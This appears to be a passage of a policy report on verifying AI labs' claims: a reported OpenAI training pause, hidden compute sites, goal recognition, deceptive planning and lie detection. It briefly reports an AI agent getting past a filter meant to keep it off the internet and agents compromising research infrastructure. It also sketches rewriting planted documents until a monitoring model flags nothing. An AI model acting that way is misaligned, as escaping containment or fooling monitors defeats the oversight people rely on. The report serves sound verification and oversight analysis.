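It also would have been impossible to judge the size of a training run from the size of one building. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster was big enough.

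The laboratory in our example could therefore fully keep its promise and still advance quickly, by ending very large runs and using the computing power for experiments and post-training. A rival government that relaxed because it believed the roadmap would be making a mistake, even though the runs had ended. Its officials would do better to track the laboratory's total computing power and the performance of its models than the size of any one run.

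### A claimed pause in training

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. (Inference means running a trained model.) The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

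The wording leaves room for a narrow reading. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, OpenAI could have continued pre-training, in which a model normally uses no tools. OpenAI also decides which models count as its most capable. Outsiders might have expected to see the following:

| Evidence | If the claim is true | If it is false | If it is true only in a narrow sense |
|---|---|---|---|
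| Satellite images of data centres | No visible change | No visible change | No visible change |
| Power use | A dip, unless other work fills the chips | No dip | Probably no dip |
| Later model releases | Some delay | No delay because of the pause | A shorter delay, or none |
| Employees' accounts | Runs stopped | Somebody may contradict the company | Some work stopped and some continued |
| Computer logs, if evaluators can read them | No covered work between the stated dates | Covered work between those dates | Other training between those dates |
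| Announcement of the restart | Covers everything that stopped | Vague, or hard to check | Names only some kinds of work |

The first three rows hardly help to confirm a pause of a few days. A data centre would look the same in satellite images during the pause, and OpenAI could use the chips to serve customers. A release can be delayed for many reasons. The remaining sources of evidence are logs, which outsiders seldom see, and people.

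An outright lie was always the least likely explanation, because many employees would have known about it and a false statement would have been risky under SB 53 while California's Attorney General was investigating the company. The narrow reading was likely even before other evidence, because OpenAI's previous pause had been narrow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company announced a pause in "some aspects" of training in August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, but smaller ones continued. OpenAI later wrote that the summer pause "did not halt all research".

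On 23 October OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For 22 days, anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought the pause was still in force. A rival government that was slowing its own programme until OpenAI resumed would have continued to do so for three weeks longer than it intended.

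The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference". The statement did not mention pre-training, which fits the narrow reading, although OpenAI may have just left it out. The 11 days count from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The wider pause was probably shorter, because OpenAI decided on it later.

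Outsiders can check part of the story. During the red-teaming, OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Brotli project has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI did the testing it had promised, but a company could do such testing without pausing training. METR and Redwood could not confirm the pause either, because their visit had ended in August. They also said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the weaknesses they had found.

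The claim was therefore probably true in a fairly narrow sense and for a short time, but the evidence that training stopped still comes mainly from OpenAI's own statements. METR's new assignment inside OpenAI could make it easier for an outsider to confirm the next pause.

### Could a developer hide an entire project?

To verify an agreement to limit AI development, governments would have to find undeclared projects. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: making sure that declared data centres obey the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden sites.

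They think the first two are feasible. At a declared site, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, rerun some of the declared work and, as a last resort, shut the site down. Inspectors with those powers could have determined whether OpenAI's pause was real. New chips are easy to track from the factory because so few companies can make them. One firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

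Hidden computing sites are the hardest to check, and smaller ones are harder to detect. Researchers measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

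Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images and missed every one below. Only four were below 10 MW, so the boundary is rough. Power records have a similar limit, because a utility can see a constant load of 10 MW, but factories and cryptocurrency miners have such loads too. The American government has counted 137 mining sites.

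These figures assume nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if somebody is, governments cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They suggest a rough ceiling of about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster, which is the number that might remain untraced after further work.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW of power. They note that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might power a secret site without using the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a site of this size could work under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Its construction would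 be hard to hide, and maintenance might later reveal it. Mines would be easier to use, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still, because equipment could arrive in normal shipments.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the sizes of sites, but not how long a site could stay hidden. A small site is easier to hide than a large one, but it would have to stay hidden for much longer to complete the same training run. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, 10,000 chips more than nine months, and 1,000 chips nearly eight years.

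A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the others, a group of 100 has an 82 per cent chance of keeping the secret for two years, and a group of 1,000 has a 14 per cent chance. Nobody has measured the real rate, which would presumably be lower where leakers face prison. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that checks on personnel could work even if a developer split its project across many small sites, because doing so would probably require many accomplices. They also recommend questioning suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment other than chips, since a hidden site would need that equipment too.

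More efficient chips make it easier to hide a training run of fixed size. According to Scher and Thiergart, the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years a site equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 32 MW instead of 130. But the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a secret project would need more power each year to match them, even with better chips. Governments are therefore more likely to notice a secret attempt to lead the field than one to reproduce what the leaders did some years ago.

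There are good objections to these estimates from both directions. The 10,000-chip boundary comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies with better sensors may find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips, which may become more useful as developers learn to train models over slow connections. They also assume that inspections would happen, and don't analyse the legal and political resistance to them or how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

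The rival government in our example has no treaty and no inspectors. With satellites, sales records and a few human sources, it would probably notice if the laboratory built a very large new site in the open. It would be much less likely to notice if the laboratory used chips it already had, in known buildings, for one more large run.

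## How well can software infer strategy from plans and behaviour?

Software can infer an agent's goal from a few actions if it is given a complete list of possible goals and the effort or resources each action takes, and if the agent isn't trying to mislead it. A government watching a laboratory's chips and buildings can seldom count on any of these conditions. Programs that look for lies in messages have a similar problem outside games, because they lose the advantage of rules that show what each player stands to gain.

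### Working backwards from costs

Plan recognition software infers an agent's probable goal from its observed actions. Many early programs compared the actions with a hand-written library of known plans. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with an ordinary planner, a program that finds an efficient sequence of actions for reaching a goal. Their method assumes that agents usually avoid wasted effort.

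The analyst supplies the starting position, the possible goals and the cost of each action. For every goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives a difference, d. The likelihood of the observations O if the agent has goal G is then:

Pr(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(βd))

The term exp(βd) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power βd. The analyst chooses a positive β, with higher values for agents who stick more closely to efficient plans. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors.

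Suppose the laboratory with the leaked roadmap moves most of its training chips into a cluster that serves customers. It might be doing what it wrote in the roadmap (goal A), or it might be planning one more very large training run (goal B). In invented units, A costs 10 with the move and 12 without it, because the laboratory would otherwise have to rent chips. B costs 13 with the move, since the laboratory would have to move the chips back, and 10 without it. With β = 1 and equal priors, the result is:

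| Goal | Cost with the move | Cost without it | d | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: serve customers | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| B: one more large run | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The answer depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for AI laboratories. If β is 0.1, the same costs give A a probability of only 0.56.

The method also considers only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed action, the formula gives the action a likelihood of one half, when one quarter would be more accurate. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation.

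They tested the method on six kinds of problem, including a word puzzle, deliveries and intrusions into computer networks. With an exact planner and 30 per cent of the agent's actions, the true goal was among those ranked most likely at least 93 per cent of the time in every category. With 10 per cent of the actions, the figure ranged from 75 to 100 per cent. In the intrusion problems, which had about 15 possible goals each, 10 per cent of the actions narrowed the list to about two, always including the right one.

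A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found did much worse in the word puzzle. After seeing 10 per cent of the actions, it never ranked the right word first, so rough estimates of how much effort a plan takes can ruin the method. None of the agents in these tests was trying to hide its goal, and all followed efficient or slightly inefficient plans.

### Choosing actions to mislead

If the laboratory actually has goal B, it can still make the move. This leaves it 3 units worse off, and the software then assigns a probability of 0.95 to the wrong goal. The trick is worthwhile if being believed is worth more than 3 units to the laboratory.

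An analyst can allow for this as they would for a staged rehearsal. If half of all laboratories with goal B would make the move as a deception, the likelihood of the move under B rises from 0.05 to about 0.52, and the probability of A falls from 0.95 to 0.63.

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, studied how long an agent can hide its goal from an observer. In their example, a convoy is taking an important passenger to one of five places, and an observer will send an assassin once the destination is clear. They call a step deceptive if the real goal is no more probable at that point than some other goal. After the last such step on a route, called the last deceptive point, the real goal is the most probable one until the convoy arrives.

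The map limits how late that point can come. Let a be the cheapest cost from the start to the real goal, b the cheapest cost from the start to a decoy, and c the cheapest cost between the two. For travel on a map, Masters and Sardina use a simpler cost difference: the cost of reaching a goal from the agent's present position, minus the cost of reaching it from the start. Suppose the agent is on the cheapest route between the real goal and the decoy, at a distance r from the real goal. The two goals are equally probable when:

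r − a = (c − r) − b, which gives r = (a + c − b) ÷ 2

Inside that distance, the decoy can no longer hide the goal. If there are several decoys, the smallest r is the one that matters.

If both places are 10 units from the start and 6 units apart, r is 3, so the agent can conceal its destination until it has 3 units left to travel. Guards who need as long to respond as the agent takes to travel 5 units will be too late if they wait for the software to rank the right goal first. They would have to act while another goal still looked at least as likely, or protect both places from the start.

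The more steps the possible goals share, the later an observer can tell which one is being pursued. A laboratory needs chips, power and buildings whether it wants to serve customers or train a very large model, so its last deceptive point may not come until it starts the training run. Israel had the same difficulty interpreting Hamas's build-up of forces.

Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems using maps from video games. Going straight to a decoy and then to the real goal made the route 74 per cent longer than the shortest one. A carefully planned ambiguous route was only 15 per cent longer and always hid the goal up to the limit. Halfway to the limit, 40 per cent of the honest shortest routes also gave no clear sign of the real goal, so an observer shouldn't treat ambiguity as proof of deception.

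A company's strategy often involves dividing resources among several goals. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to a large team that must send a certain share of its members to each of several places. The team either exaggerates its movement towards a false division or keeps the true one ambiguous. Both methods worked in a study of 320 people, who also tended to expect the team to go to places near its starting point. Analysts watching an AI laboratory may similarly expect it to do whatever it could do soonest.

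### Observers who learn or become suspicious

The observer in *Deceptive Path-Planning* doesn't expect to be deceived. Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?*, point out that models of this kind always make assumptions about whether the agent knows somebody is watching and whether it is cooperative or hostile. Changing these assumptions helps the observer less than one might hope.

Deception can still work on people who know it is possible. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, asked 69 such people to estimate where a simulated agent was going. They identified a deceptive agent's goal less reliably than an honest agent's, although the deceptive agent's goal became clearer as it took more steps.

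Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, came closer to modelling a suspicious observer. They noticed that the 2010 formula can give more confident predictions as an agent behaves more strangely. If the laboratory in the example also wasted 5 units on something that helped neither goal, both values of d would rise by 5, and the probability of A would go up from 0.95 to 0.99.

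They address this by measuring the agent's rationality. For each goal, they divide the lowest cost of reaching it by the lowest cost of reaching it with a plan that includes everything the agent has done. The highest ratio is the agent's rationality score. The laboratory scores 1 after the original move, which is a perfectly efficient step towards A, and about 0.67 after the wasted effort. As an agent's rationality falls, the method lowers β, which makes the probabilities of the goals more equal. A system could report possible deception when its confidence drops below a chosen level.

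This measure should catch clumsy deception better than skilful deception. A laboratory that makes one efficient move towards the wrong goal still scores 1, and the ambiguous routes that were only 15 per cent longer would look nearly rational. The measure would also flag a laboratory that was merely disorganised. Human suspicion is an imperfect guide too. In *Generation of Suspicious Behavior*, by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, people found computer-generated loitering suspicious for longer than obfuscation or deception.

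People can also remain deceived after the last deceptive point. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, model an observer who favours existing beliefs, notices only some events and gradually forgets them. In one example, they use the probabilities from each step as the priors for the next, and the observer keeps believing in the wrong goal even after the agent has reached its real one. Each new likelihood already covers all the earlier steps, so this method wrongly counts the early evidence repeatedly. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may be wrong, but they want to predict what people will believe.

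An observer who sees the same agent many times has a better chance. Cao, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (May 2026), using 400 rounds on grids with five possible destinations. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest routes. In each round it saw roughly the first half of the agent's route and guessed the destination. It then received the true destination and the full route, and updated before the next round.

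Fixed methods of deception worked at first but became steadily less effective as the network learned their patterns. An agent that changed its behaviour after every round also fell behind, because it was always responding to an observer that had already improved. Cao and colleagues' method adds a second adjustment every two rounds to account for how the observer is likely to learn. The observer assigned the true destination a lower probability under this method than under any other, though the routes were slightly longer. In a further test, simulated pirates chased the agent towards the observer's best guess of its destination. The capture rate rose for every method as the observer gained experience, but it rose most slowly for the new one.

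Both sides had unusually good information. The observer learned the truth after every round, whereas an analyst may wait years to learn what a laboratory intended and will never see 400 comparable decisions. The agent saw the observer's guess after every round, but a laboratory could learn the government's estimates only if it had a source inside the government or officials revealed them.

The observer can also look for evidence that the agent finds harder to control. Le (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze*, reports promising results from using both people's actions and where they looked to infer their goals, in studies of 30 people playing a navigation game and 40 playing the board game Ticket to Ride. Analysts studying a laboratory have no gaze data, but they might be able to use its power consumption in a similar way.

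### Lies in Diplomacy

Researchers can use the board game Diplomacy to compare what players say with what they do. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises.

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues collected more than 17,000 messages from 12 games. Players marked each message they sent as true or a lie, and marked whether they believed each message they received. About 5 per cent of the messages were lies.

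Of the 2,741 messages in the test data, 240 were lies. Players judged about 88 per cent of the messages correctly, but somebody who believed every message would have been right 91 per cent of the time. Two more useful measures when lies are rare are precision, the share of doubted messages that were lies, and recall, the share of lies that players doubted. The published scores imply a precision of about 27 per cent and a recall of about 19 per cent.

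A player's doubt was still some evidence of a lie. Players doubted about 19 per cent of lies but only 5 per cent of true messages, so a doubt multiplied the odds of a lie by nearly four. In laboratory studies where people judge strangers, a doubt multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. The players knew the position on the board and had dealt with one another before, which probably helped. The study's best program, which used earlier messages and the balance of power between the two players, did nearly as well as the players.

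In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues assessed proposals in the game Diplomacy by estimating who would benefit if the listener accepted them. Their program extracts the proposed moves from a message, then uses software trained to play Diplomacy to estimate how good the resulting positions would be for each player. A proposal is suspicious if it looks attractive to the listener but would let the proposer gain at the listener's expense by making different moves from those proposed. The program combines these estimates with features of the message's wording.

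Wongkamjan and colleagues report that their program detected lies with high precision, while a language model doing the same task wrongly flagged many true messages. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 messages are lies. A program that catches 40 of them but also flags 190 true messages has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of only 17 per cent. A second program that catches 12 lies and flags one true message has a recall of 24 per cent and a precision of 92 per cent. A player could act on every warning from the second program, but it misses 38 of the 50 lies, so the player would still have to be cautious about messages it doesn't flag.

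In Diplomacy, some proposals give the player who makes them a much better opportunity for betrayal than others, and software can estimate the difference. Asking how much the author would gain from deception is less useful when analysing an AI laboratory's roadmap, because nearly every laboratory has a motive to mislead its rivals.

### Language models as judges and forecasters

A language model can read far more messages than an analyst can, but this helps only if it can tell lies from truths. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine tested AI judges in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025). In one comparison, the AI recognised 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of true statements. Because it called most statements lies, its judgement that a statement was a lie raised the odds of that by only about 7 per cent. In other settings it tended to believe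 people. The best models today are much more capable than those in the study, but anyone using one as a lie detector should still test it on true statements as well as lies.

A deceiver can also exploit a publicly available model. A laboratory planting a roadmap could run drafts through the model it expects the government to use, and rewrite them until the model flags nothing suspicious. The laboratory would then have the kind of feedback that the deceptive agent had in Cao and colleagues' experiment, without needing a spy.

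The evidence on forecasting is more encouraging. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how well models and people predict future events. It uses a version of the Brier score, in which zero is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. It projected that models would match superforecasters towards the end of 2026.

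Such scores may not apply to strategic decisions. Many ForecastBench questions concern series such as share prices, for which a model has plenty of past data. Whether a laboratory will follow a leaked roadmap depends on private decisions with few precedents, and the forecaster may have to rely on documents that somebody wrote to mislead them.

Researchers could test models on old documents whose outcomes are known, but the models may already know those outcomes. Daniel Paleka and colleagues warn about this leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). For example, a model trained on news from February 2026 could easily "predict" that Anthropic would drop its 2023 pledge to pause. A model with older training data might still find the answer through a search engine. For a fair test, researchers would record the model's forecasts before the decisions are made and later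 compare them with forecasts from analysts who had the same documents.

### From games to companies and states

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods for predicting what other agents will do. One of its basic questions is whether the modeller knows which factors influence the agent's decisions. If the modeller doesn't know them and can't reconstruct them from past behaviour, the predictions can be very unreliable. In Diplomacy, all the players want to control the map and everybody can see the pieces. But outsiders rarely know all the factors that matter to a laboratory's directors, and the directors may disagree among themselves.

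Plan-recognition software also can't infer a goal that the analyst left off the list. Suppose the laboratory moved its chips because it wants to advance through experiments and post-training, which can share hardware with the customer service. Say this third goal costs 11 to reach with the move and 14 without it. Adding it with the same prior as A and B cuts the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.47 and gives the new goal 0.51. An analyst who considered only A and B would have been very confident in A and probably wrong. OpenAI's development of GPT-5 could have misled an observer in the same way.

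Convincing output can hide these gaps. Kott and Ownby describe CADET, an older program that filled in the details of US Army battle plans and estimated enemy reactions. Nine officers graded its plans alongside plans by human staff, without knowing which were which. On average, they gave CADET's plans 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4. Human staff needed about 16 person-hours per plan, while someone using CADET needed 0.4. The program worked backwards from events a human had chosen and did no looking ahead, although its plans appeared to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead. It had no way to reason about deception, emotion, politics or how organisations make decisions. A language model's fluent account of a laboratory's strategy deserves the same caution, because an analyst can't tell from the prose whether the model has considered that a document might be planted.

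The methods should work better on narrower problems. A company that detects an intruder in its network knows how its machines connect and can list the ones worth attacking, which is close to the situation in Ramírez and Geffner's tests. It can also place its most valuable machines far from the others, so that an intruder heading for them has to reveal the goal earlier. A government can't rearrange a foreign laboratory, but it could negotiate an agreement that requires the laboratory to keep its training chips in a separate building from those that serve customers. Observers could then tell sooner whether the laboratory was preparing for a large training run or to serve customers.
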